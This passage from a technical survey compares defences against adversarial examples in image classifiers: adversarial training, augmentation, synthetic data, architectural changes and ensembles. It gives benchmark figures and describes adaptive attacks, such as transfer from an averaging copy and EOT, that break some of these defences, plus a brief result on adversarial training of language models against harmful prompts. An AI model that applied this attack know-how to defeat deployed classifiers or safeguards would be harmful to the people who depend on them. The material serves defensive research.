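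This undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of up to 8/255 does not alter the true answer. It also makes the remaining gap between models and people look smaller. The ceiling is less certain. All three people belonged to the research team, and CIFAR-10's pictures are so small that some are hard to recognise even before an attack. The 90% prediction is extrapolated from far smaller training runs, and the number of invalid pictures depends on which model the attacker targets. The two estimates may agree partly by chance.

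The formula also describes one family of convolutional networks trained in one way. TRADES gained nine points without a larger network, so a better training method could change the formula's constants. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that better algorithms and architectures offer more than scaling alone.

### The accuracy given up

Most papers on adversarial training report a robust model's accuracy on unaltered pictures without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference for all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards. It subtracts the accuracy of each of these ordinary models from the robust model's own: the best, the median, the best available in the year the robust model appeared, and one with the same architecture. The table gives the average differences.

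| Benchmark and budget | Models | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Gap to the same architecture | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 12.01 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 7.71 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 29.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 17.88 points |

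Comparing models of the same architecture gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models may also have better architectures and more training data. The estimate is still approximate because, for 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 13.96 points, though this is based on only ten models, and the other gaps change by about half a point or less.

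These averages cover models from 2018 to 2024 and overstate how much accuracy a defender has to give up today. Bartoldson and colleagues' model is 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard, though it is a larger network trained on far more data. On ImageNet, the average robust model's accuracy rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best ordinary model's rose from 87.54% to 91.00%. The gap shrank from 25 points to under 14.

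Whether the price is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Let g be the accuracy lost on unaltered pictures and r the robust accuracy, and suppose that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. If all errors are equally costly, the robust model makes fewer of them when attacks make up more than

g / (g + r)

of all inputs. For the average CIFAR-10 model this is 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44), or about 12%. For Bartoldson and colleagues' model it is about 1.5% compared with the leaderboard's ordinary model, and about 7% compared with the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. If an error caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the average model's threshold falls from 12% to 1.4%. A photo-sorting service will hardly see that many attacks, but a filter for banned pictures might.

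### What robust accuracy costs an attacker

The leading model misclassifies 632 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures without any attack. AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 1,997 with changes of at most 8/255. For the remaining 7,371, or about 74%, an attacker needs a larger change or a better attack. Against an ordinary model, changes of at most 8/255 are enough for every picture.

The leaderboard doesn't show how much larger a change must be to fool a robust model, because it records only success or failure at one budget. As a rough example from ImageNet, a change of 0.007 was enough to fool GoogLeNet on the photograph Goodfellow and colleagues used as an illustration. If a robust model withstands 4/255, or about 0.016, on the same photograph, the attacker needs a change more than 2.2 times as large. To measure the increase properly, a tester would have to find the smallest successful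 change for each picture on both models and compare the medians.

Extra computation helps an attacker very little against adversarial training. Wang cut the main attacks from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB to save time, and the measured accuracies were only about half a point higher than on the leaderboard. Most images that end up misclassified are misclassified early in the attack. Against a random purifier, by contrast, an attacker can recover much of the success lost to randomness by averaging over more draws. But adversarial training doesn't increase the computation needed for each gradient, since the robust network runs at the same speed as an ordinary one of the same size.

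The 74% figure greatly overstates the protection against an attacker who can choose which picture to alter. If each picture independently has a 26% chance of giving a wrong answer under attack, at least one of ten will do so about 95% of the time. An attacker who has the model's weights can find that picture before sending anything to the target. Someone who has to alter one particular photograph can't switch to an easier one. The leaderboard also counts any wrong label as a success, so it understates the difficulty for an attacker who needs a specific wrong label.

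### Larger budgets and unfamiliar attacks

Real attackers don't have to stay within the budget used in training. A sticker on a road sign can change some pixels by the full range of the colour scale, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The defender can train with a larger budget, but the model must then ignore larger differences between pictures, including some that distinguish one class from another. Bunzel's results are consistent with this. The CIFAR-10 models trained for the weaker Euclidean budget lose 3.50 points on average, and those trained for 8/255 lose 7.59.

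Adversarial training also protects models against some attacks not used in training. Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, then tested it with AutoAttack at a Euclidean budget of 2.0. Its accuracy was 49.12%, compared with 46.16% under the ℓ∞ attack it was trained to resist. An earlier model of the same size scored 37.52% on the Euclidean test and 44.04% on the ℓ∞ test, so two models with similar scores on the standard ℓ∞ test can differ considerably on another.

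The Euclidean test wasn't especially severe. A change of length 2.0, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by only about 1.3/255, well inside the training budget. The attacker could also concentrate the change in a few values, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget. The result therefore shows resistance to a different attack of moderate strength, but is little evidence of resistance to large stickers or rotated pictures.

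*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports larger gains, with models that beat the previous best results by about 14 points under Euclidean attacks and 13 points under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. The models had not been trained on either kind of attack. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial training helped networks cope with changes to a picture's structure but not to its range of colours.

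Defenders can respond by training on several attack types. For each picture they run an attack of every type and train on whichever raises the loss most:

min over θ of E[ max over types i of ( max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

Sᵢ is the set of changes that type i permits. With three types and ten steps each, an update takes 31 gradient calculations instead of 11. Picking one type at random for each batch keeps this at 11, but the model trains on each type only a third as often. Either way, the model has to withstand more kinds of change with the same capacity, so it usually does somewhat worse against each type than a model trained for that type alone.

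Separate scores for each type of attack can overstate a model's accuracy against an attacker who can use either. If a model classifies 60% of pictures correctly under ℓ∞ attacks and 65% under Euclidean ones, its accuracy against such an attacker could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. RobustBench ranks models separately for the two types, so a defender who expects both has to test the model on each picture with both.

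## Benchmark tests of data augmentation

Data augmentation takes much less computation than adversarial training because the defender enlarges the training set without attacking the model. The term covers three practices with very different results: altering images by simple rules during ordinary training, applying the same rules during adversarial training, and adding synthetic images from a generative model.

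### Augmentation on its own

These are the main rules for altering pictures:

- Padding and cropping adds a border of four pixels to a 32-by-32 picture, then cuts out a random piece of the original size. Many defenders also flip pictures at random.
- Noise augmentation adds a random amount to each colour value.
- Cutout blanks out a patch of the picture, while CutMix replaces it with a patch from another picture.
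- Mixup blends two whole pictures and their labels. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, the network learns to give "cat" a probability of 0.7.
- AugMix puts one picture through several random chains of simple operations, such as rotation, and blends the results. IPMix mixes whole images, patches and single pixels while keeping the original label.

Rule-based augmentation helps against natural corruptions such as blur, fog and camera noise, for which RobustBench has a separate ranking. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that the top models in that ranking use only rule-based augmentation, whereas the top models for adversarial robustness all use generated data. Blur doesn't depend on the model's weights, so a network trained on many random distortions will probably cope with it, but an attacker looks for the change that affects that particular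 network most.

Random changes rarely come close to that worst case. In the linear classifier from earlier, coin-toss shifts typically moved the score by 0.017, while aligned shifts of the same size moved it by 0.96. To match the attack's effect, random shifts would have to change every colour value by about 1.7, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random noise also does little to change which features a model uses. In the artificial task with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.1 against the label. Suppose the defender instead adds or subtracts 0.1 at random during training. The changes nearly cancel, so the average of the weak features typically moves by only 0.001, compared with the 0.05 that identifies the label. The model can still rely on the weak features, and the attack still works. (Noise serves a different purpose in randomized smoothing.)

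There are few direct tests of augmentation alone against strong attacks. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) lists Cutout, CutMix and Mixup among the defences against adversarial examples, but leaves them out of its main experiments because they were ineffective on both of its datasets, one of clothing and one of faces. It gives no figures for augmentation. For comparison, undefended networks under AutoAttack had 8.0% accuracy on clothing and zero on faces, while adversarially trained networks had 76.6% and 37.4%.

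Augmentation alone may still help a little, as it apparently did for the classifier behind ME-Net. But *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), one of the papers that Duddu and colleagues cite in favour of augmentation, tested it only together with adversarial training.

### Robust overfitting and weight averaging

During adversarial training, a network's robust accuracy can keep rising on the training images while it falls on new ones, which is called robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it also happens with ten-step PGD.

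*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10 in which a model was trained for 400 passes through the training set. Its robust accuracy on test pictures reached 54.37% at pass 91 and then fell to 45.29%. By the end, robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on the training pictures than on the test pictures. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures fell by only two points, so a defender who checked only this figure would have missed most of the loss of robustness.

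The usual remedy is early stopping, in which the defender regularly attacks the network on held-out images and keeps the version that does best. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that adding Cutout or Mixup slowed the decline but worked no better than early stopping alone. Two other teams also failed to improve robustness with augmentation beyond cropping and flipping.

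Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation does help if the defender also averages the network's weights over time. After each training step, the defender updates a running average:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

θ stands for the current weights and θ′ for the average, which the finished model uses to answer queries. The decay rate τ determines how quickly older weights fade from the average. With τ set to 0.999, the average mainly reflects the last 1,000 steps, or about ten passes through CIFAR-10.

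The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, for an adversarially trained network of 36 million parameters.

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| Mixup | not reported | 55.35% |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% |

Without averaging, CutMix was about a point worse than cropping, which helps to explain why earlier teams had dismissed such methods. With averaging, it was three points better than cropping and also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 84.32% to 86.09%. It adds hardly any computation to training.

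Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing weight averaging to a vote among versions of the network from different times in training. A vote helps most when the versions are equally good but make different mistakes. The researchers compared three versions from one CutMix run, which had similar robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test pictures, each version failed on an average of 888 that both of the others classified correctly.

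With cropping alone, robust overfitting makes later versions of the model worse, so a long average includes too many poor ones. Cropping did best with τ = 0.9925, which averages over only about 130 steps. With CutMix, a longer average always gave a better result.

Mixup's gain of 0.91 points is less certain, because the cropping baseline's scores had a standard deviation of 0.39 points between runs. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that Mixup's blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, while CutMix preserves that detail within each patch. Their best Mixup setting produced blends close to the original pictures, whereas CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in pictures 32 pixels wide.

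Augmentation methods that improve ordinary accuracy can reduce robustness. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the same research, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found this for AutoAugment and RandAugment, which apply combinations of operations tuned for ordinary classification. The benefit of CutMix also depends on the images. It added only half a point on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers in which one image often contains several digits.

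### Training on synthetic pictures

Even with CutMix, networks trained only on CIFAR-10 fell far short of those that also had extra real photographs. One likely reason is that altered pictures stay too close to the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues looked for each altered picture's nearest neighbour among the training pictures, the test pictures and the other altered pictures. For CutMix, 84% of the neighbours were training pictures and 4% were test pictures. For pictures from a diffusion model, the shares were 22% and 20%, so they covered the space between the originals much better.

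Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used such pictures as follows:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.
2. Generate a million new pictures and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Train a new network on a mixture of original and generated pictures, attacking both kinds at every step.

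A classifier with no adversarial robustness can label the generated pictures, because a generative model is unlikely to produce an adversarial example by chance. The labels are therefore mostly right, and they don't have to be perfect. With a labelling classifier that was only 74% accurate, the 36-million-parameter network still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% without generated pictures.

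With the better labelling classifier, a million pictures raised this network's robust accuracy to 60.73%. The robust accuracy of a network with 267 million parameters rose from 57.14% to 63.58%, and then to 66.10% with 100 million pictures and five times as many training passes. Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose much less, from 44.44% to 45.30%, perhaps because ImageNet already has over a million training pictures.

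### Quality and quantity

Wang and colleagues repeated the approach with a newer diffusion model, EDM. The next table compares sources of a million extra training pictures for the 36-million-parameter network. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, and lower is better.

| Source of extra pictures | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Blurry pictures drawn from a simple Gaussian model | 117.62 | 55.37% |
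| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, an early diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |
| EDM | 1.82 | 63.35% |

Better generated images generally make networks more robust, but FID alone doesn't determine how much they help. StyleGAN2 has a lower (better) FID than DDPM, yet its images improved robustness less. Gowal and colleagues found signs that StyleGAN2 had partly memorised the training set. Some of EDM's lead comes from using class labels to generate images, since robust accuracy was lower, at 62.45%, without them.

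Wang and colleagues also varied the quality of one model's output by changing the number of denoising steps. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and a robust accuracy of 57.78%, while ten gave 2.48 and 62.81%. Twenty steps raised robust accuracy by only another half a point, and further steps did not improve it.

The first few hundred thousand generated images improve robust accuracy the most. With 400 training passes, it rose from 54.37% with no generated images to 58.85% with 100,000 and 62.76% with 500,000, by which point robust overfitting had practically disappeared. Increasing the number to 50 million added less than two percentage points.

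Wang and colleagues attribute this levelling off to the network's limited capacity, but the length of training also set a limit. Each pass used 50,000 pictures, of which at most 80% were generated, so over 400 passes the network could train on at most 16 million generated pictures, even when 50 million were available. With 20 million generated pictures, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated pictures, doubling the passes to 800 did not improve robust accuracy.

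Once a defender has good synthetic pictures, simpler augmentation rules add very little. In tests by Rebuffi and colleagues, adding CutMix to DDPM pictures left the smaller network's robust accuracy at 60.73% and raised the larger one's from 63.58% to 64.20%. With a million EDM pictures, Wang and colleagues got 63.35% with ordinary cropping and flipping and 62.81% with CutMix. Four other methods also brought no improvement.

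Recent work focuses more on how defenders choose and use generated data. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* notes that synthetic pictures are less useful for training because they still differ from real ones in quality and appearance. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also used the diffusion model's internal representations of pictures as a training signal. This consistently improved robustness in tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and complemented the benefit of the generated pictures.

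For language models, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports an even larger effect of data quality. A generator produced 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour. The researchers trained one model on the 16 prompts most likely to draw the harmful answer from the target model, and another on the 16 least likely. At equal levels of compliance, robustness was 78% for the first model and 39% for the second. Because this selection uses information about what works as an attack, the result is weak evidence about data drawn at random.

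### The effect on an attacker

Augmentation alone makes attacks almost no harder, since small, well-aimed changes still fool the model. Combined with adversarial training, it can improve robustness considerably. For the 36-million-parameter network, CutMix with weight averaging raised robust accuracy about three percentage points above the 54.44% baseline, and 20 million generated pictures with longer training raised it about 13 points above the baseline. With that larger gain, an attacker limited to changes of 8/255 fails on nearly 1,300 more of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures and needs a larger change or a better attack for each of them.

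The defender does the extra computation for this improvement before the model enters service. Generating 20 million pictures at 20 denoising steps each takes at least 400 million runs of the diffusion network, and the longer training uses six times as many passes.

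## Benchmark tests of architecture

Adversarial training and data augmentation change a network's weights but not its structure. Defenders have also tried changing the structure, for example by adding network layers, smoothing the activation functions or filtering signals inside the network. It is hard to tell how much these changes help, because most studies combine them with adversarial training, as *NERO-Net* (2026) points out. The most useful experiments vary the structure and keep the training method fixed.

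### Width and depth

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the depth of WideResNet-34-10, a convolutional network often used for CIFAR-10. The standard version has three stages of five residual blocks each. The researchers tried every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks per stage and gave all 125 networks the same adversarial training. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy under PGD varied by about six percentage points, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It had half as many parameters as the standard network, which ranked 45th.

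*RobArch* (2023) reports a similar pattern for networks with four stages. Its best arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks, compared with 3, 4, 6 and 3 in the standard ResNet-50.

Huang and colleagues explain their result as a trade-off. A network needs capacity to learn from adversarial examples, but extra width and depth also raise an upper limit on its Lipschitz constant, the most it can magnify a change in its input. If the weights are random with standard deviation σ, each layer of width h multiplies this limit by 2√h × σ. With σ = 0.1, the factor is 2 for a width of 100 and 4 for a width of 400, so widening ten layers from 100 to 400 raises the limit from about a thousand to about a million. This only weakly supports the explanation, because designers normally give wider layers smaller starting weights, which cancels the effect, and the true constant may be far below the limit.

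Larger networks still tend to be more robust. Using the same adversarial training for both, Gonçalves and colleagues got 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack from ResNet-18 and 48.18% from WideResNet-34-10, which has four times as many parameters and needs twelve times as much computation per image.

### Activation functions

A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. This corner makes it harder to generate good adversarial examples during training, so a smoother activation function might make the network more robust. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) compared several activation functions in a ResNet-18 with otherwise identical adversarial training. Under APGD, robust accuracy was 47.77% with ReLU, compared with 49.12% and 48.54% with the smooth functions GELU and SiLU. But it was only 46.65% with ELU, which has no corner either.

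How sharply the function bends also matters. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested families of functions that include

σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

This function is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its greatest curvature, measured by the second derivative, is α/2. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the greatest curvature was between 4 and 10 (α between 8 and 20), well above ordinary SiLU's 0.5. The peak was in this range for two networks, two datasets and three methods of adversarial training, although Yu and colleagues trained each version only once. They suggest that too little curvature limits what the network can learn, while too much makes the loss very sensitive to small changes in the weights, which tends to hurt robustness on new images.

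Hidden gradients are an unlikely explanation for these gains, since a smooth function gives the attacker cleaner gradients than ReLU does.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

After adversarial training, large transformers and large convolutional networks are about equally robust on ImageNet. Amini and colleagues report accuracies for two models from the same earlier study, 59.56% under AutoAttack for Swin-L, a transformer, and 60.28% under APGD-CE for ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network. APGD-CE is one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so ConvNeXt-L's accuracy under all four can't be higher than 60.28%. RaWideResNet, another convolutional network, had 52.24% under APGD-CE. The two convolutional networks differ more from each other than ConvNeXt-L seems to differ from Swin-L, but they also differ in size and training.

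Using an unexpected architecture gives little protection against transfer attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports tests that used convolutional networks and transformers as both substitutes and targets. In every combination, attacks built on adversarially trained substitutes transferred better than those built on ordinary ones. Publishing a robust model of either kind therefore gives attackers a better substitute.

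### The first layer

A network's stem is the part that first turns pixels into features. In a vision transformer, the stem usually cuts the image into non-overlapping patches and converts each in one step. A convolutional stem slides small filters across overlapping regions of the image, so features change less abruptly from one patch to the next.

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, changed the first layer of several convolutional networks to see whether structure alone could provide robustness, without training on adversarial or noisy pictures. In ResNet-20, they enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 pixels to 15 by 15, a size that can average out fine-grained perturbations, and raised the number of filters from 16 to 256. They also added max-pooling, which kept only the largest value in each 5 by 5 neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from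 12.41% to 55.14%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 91.26% to 83.09%.

This test used a perturbation budget of only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Amini and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-18 without any defence kept 49.09% accuracy under APGD at that budget, so the large improvement partly reflects how fragile the original ResNet-20 was.

Suresh and colleagues used only standard attacks. In five of their seven comparisons, 40-step PGD did slightly less damage than one-step FGSM, which can be a sign of misleading gradients. The evidence is weak here because one step often does nearly as much damage as many when the allowed perturbation is so small. An adaptive attacker might look for coarser patterns that survive the large filters.

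The new first layer couldn't protect ImageNet models by itself. With adversarial training, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 1.05% to 52.95%, but the comparison is misleading. The baseline's accuracy under FGSM was 42.36%, and such a large gap between the two attacks is typical of catastrophic overfitting. The new layer may have prevented that failure, but a defender could also prevent it by changing the training.

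### Denoising blocks

A perturbation that is tiny in the picture can grow as it passes through a network and produce strong signals in parts of the picture that contain nothing relevant. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, added blocks that smooth these internal signals. Their best version replaces the signal xᵢ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

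yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ

The function f gives more weight to positions with similar signals, and C rescales the weights. A small learned layer then processes the average, and the block adds the result to the original signal to preserve useful detail.

The network kept 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under a white-box attack, compared with 27.9% for the previous best method. The table shows how much of the improvement came from the blocks.

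| Model | Accuracy after 10 PGD steps | Accuracy after 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best method, on a different network | 27.9% | not reported |
| ResNet-152 with large-scale adversarial training | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| The same with four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The blocks account for only 3.2 of the 27.8 points. The other 24.6 came from the different network and from adversarial training with 30 attack steps per update. Adversarially training the network without the blocks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics cards.

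The smaller gain seems to come from denoising. Blocks with the same number of parameters but no denoising step helped less than any of the denoising versions. The denoising blocks are differentiable, so ordinary PGD already takes them into account, and their advantage remained after 2,000 steps. However, the attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

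### Suppressing and rescaling feature channels

A feature channel in a convolutional network is the map of signals that one filter produces. Some feature channels respond much more strongly to adversarial pictures than to ordinary ones. The modules CAS (which also appears in the benchmark tests of adversarial training) and CIFS try to identify these channels for each picture and suppress them.

Gonçalves and colleagues tested both modules on two networks and three datasets, with three methods of adversarial training. In all 18 combinations, both lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, though they often raised it under PGD.

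Their own module, activation amplification and attenuation (A3), weakens signals instead of removing them. It learns to mark some of the feature channels. If s₁ is the total strength of all the signals and s₂ the strength of those in the marked channels, it calculates

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

The module then multiplies the marked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, f is 0.67, so the marked channels keep a third of their strength and the others two-thirds. During training, the module also makes an amplified copy of the signals, with the marked channels multiplied by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f. Two extra loss terms train the network to do better with the weakened signals than with the amplified ones.

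The table gives results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Module | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CIFS | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| A3, switched off after training | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Gonçalves and colleagues report a gain of 4.99 points for A3 against their own combination of attacks, but the gain under AutoAttack is 3.00 points. When the module is switched off after training, 2.44 of those 3.00 points remain. Most of the gain under AutoAttack therefore comes from the way A3 changes training, and the rescaling adds only about half a point.

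The tests of A3 included a check for obfuscated gradients, in which longer attacks and larger budgets reduced accuracy, as they should. The tests did not include an attack designed specifically against A3. Such an attack is needed because A3 widened the gap between PGD and AutoAttack from about 5 points to 11, which suggests that PGD works poorly against the module. An attacker could start by building adversarial examples with A3 switched off, then try them with it on.

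### Components that block small signals

MeanSparse is applied to a network that has already had adversarial training. It measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel's signals over the training set, then replaces every signal within ασ of the mean with the mean. If μ = 2, σ = 1 and α = 0.25, every value between 1.75 and 2.25 becomes 2, so an attacker's change from 2.05 to 2.15 has no effect. Ordinary pictures lose little information, because values so close to the mean are common and do little to distinguish one picture from another.

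Measuring the signals took under two minutes for CIFAR-10. Besides their gain on CIFAR-10, Amini and colleagues reported gains under AutoAttack of 2.11 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.56 on ImageNet, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

The blocked range has a gradient of zero, so the module needs an adaptive test. Amini and colleagues designed one that discouraged the attacker from relying on changes the module would block. On a ResNet-18, this test removed only about 0.3 points of a 2.3-point gain. Robustness to the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also improved. But the later attack with BPDA, which left the CIFAR-10 model slightly below its original score, shows that both checks were too weak. Like PGD, a gradient-free search gets no signal from changes that the module blocks. The gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may disappear in the same way.

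The final step of a network normally multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class. Wang replaces it with a step that chooses the class whose typical features are nearest to the input's. He argues that an attacker can change a distance proportionally less than a product. This doesn't guarantee a more stable answer, since choosing the nearest of several fixed points is also a linear rule. In Wang's full design, the points depend on the network's predictions, which can change abruptly and hide the gradient. He therefore tests it with AutoAttack and with attacks built on several substitutes, including the original classifier.

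### A multi-resolution ensemble

The clearest warning about hidden gradients is a defence that seemed to make adversarial training unnecessary. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, under AutoAttack with the standard budget of 8/255. Light adversarial training raised them to 78% and 51%, well above the best published results.

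The defence makes four copies of each picture, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and adds noise and small random shifts. It then enlarges the copies to the same size and feeds them all to one network. It also takes separate predictions from many of the network's layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car may leave earlier layers still predicting dog.

A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that one badly fooled layer can't decide the result. Suppose three layers score "cat" and "dog" as (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20). Averaging gives 3 for "cat" and 8.7 for "dog", so "dog" would win because of the third layer alone. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score, which is zero for both here, and takes a middle-ranking score for each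 class, such as the median. The median is 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so "cat" wins.

Each class's score depends on one layer at a time, and the layer it depends on keeps changing, which makes the defence harder to attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, avoided this problem by attacking a copy of the model that averaged the layers' scores, then using the resulting images against the real defence. The table gives the accuracy of models they trained with the published code. From the third attack on, each row adds to the one before.

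| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more random draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The final attack required no new techniques. It used up to 400 steps with 100 random draws per step, or as many as 40,000 gradients per picture.

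Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed out that attacks on their model produced changes people could interpret, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat", and they expected models with this property to be robust. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust models often have this property, but that it doesn't prove robustness.

The first version of the re-test also had an error. Each round of the attack measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so 20 rounds could change a pixel value by up to 160/255. This made the defence's accuracy appear to be near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the mistake, and the table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial pictures and checking them with a separate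 program.

Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, under attacks that stayed within the budget. The small ResNet-18 tested by Gonçalves and colleagues reached 21.26% on the same dataset with ordinary adversarial training.

### Structure and training compared

Amini and colleagues tested one ResNet-18 design at many budgets, so these gains can be expressed as the size of the change an attacker needs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under APGD.

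| Budget | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with MeanSparse | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 56.36% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 14.52% | 77.72% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0.01% | 49.12% |
| 9/255 | not reported | not reported | 42.77% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 11.97% |

With adversarial training, an attacker must change the input eight times as much to bring accuracy down to about 49%. MeanSparse without adversarial training raises the necessary change by less than a fifth, even against an attack that isn't adapted to it.

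The multi-resolution ensemble kept about 11% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. The ordinary ResNet-18 falls to that level at just under 2/255, and the adversarially trained one at about 16/255. The comparison is rough, because the ensemble used a much larger network and the re-test covered only 100 images, but it suggests that architecture alone can noticeably improve robustness, though less than adversarial training does.

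In a network that already has adversarial training, the better-supported structural changes add about one to four points of accuracy under attack, and choosing the right depth for each stage can add slightly more. At perturbation sizes near 8/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 loses about six points for each extra 1/255. If other networks behave similarly, an attacker can cancel a three-point gain by increasing the perturbation from 8/255 to about 8.5/255.

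## Layers compared side by side and combined

The gains reported for different layers are hard to compare because the studies used different networks, images and attack budgets. A few studies have tested several defences under one protocol. Others have examined whether combining layers gives a defender the benefit of all of them.

### Training and cleaning at four resolutions

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* compares adversarial training with two input-level defences, JPEG compression and a learned denoiser. The researchers used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators. They scaled each dataset to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. At each width they built four network types in four versions (undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG compression, and with the denoiser), for a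 total of 64 models per dataset.

They then used PGD to find the smallest change that fooled each model on each picture, and reported the size that was enough for 90% of the pictures. This size is a mean squared error, and its square root is the typical change to a colour value. On food pictures 64 pixels wide, fooling the undefended ResNet-50 took a typical change of about 0.9/255, and fooling the adversarially trained one took about 4.5/255.

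The table shows how many times larger the change had to be than for the same type of network without a defence, again on food pictures 64 pixels wide.

| Network | JPEG | Denoiser | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| MobileNet | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| EfficientNet | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

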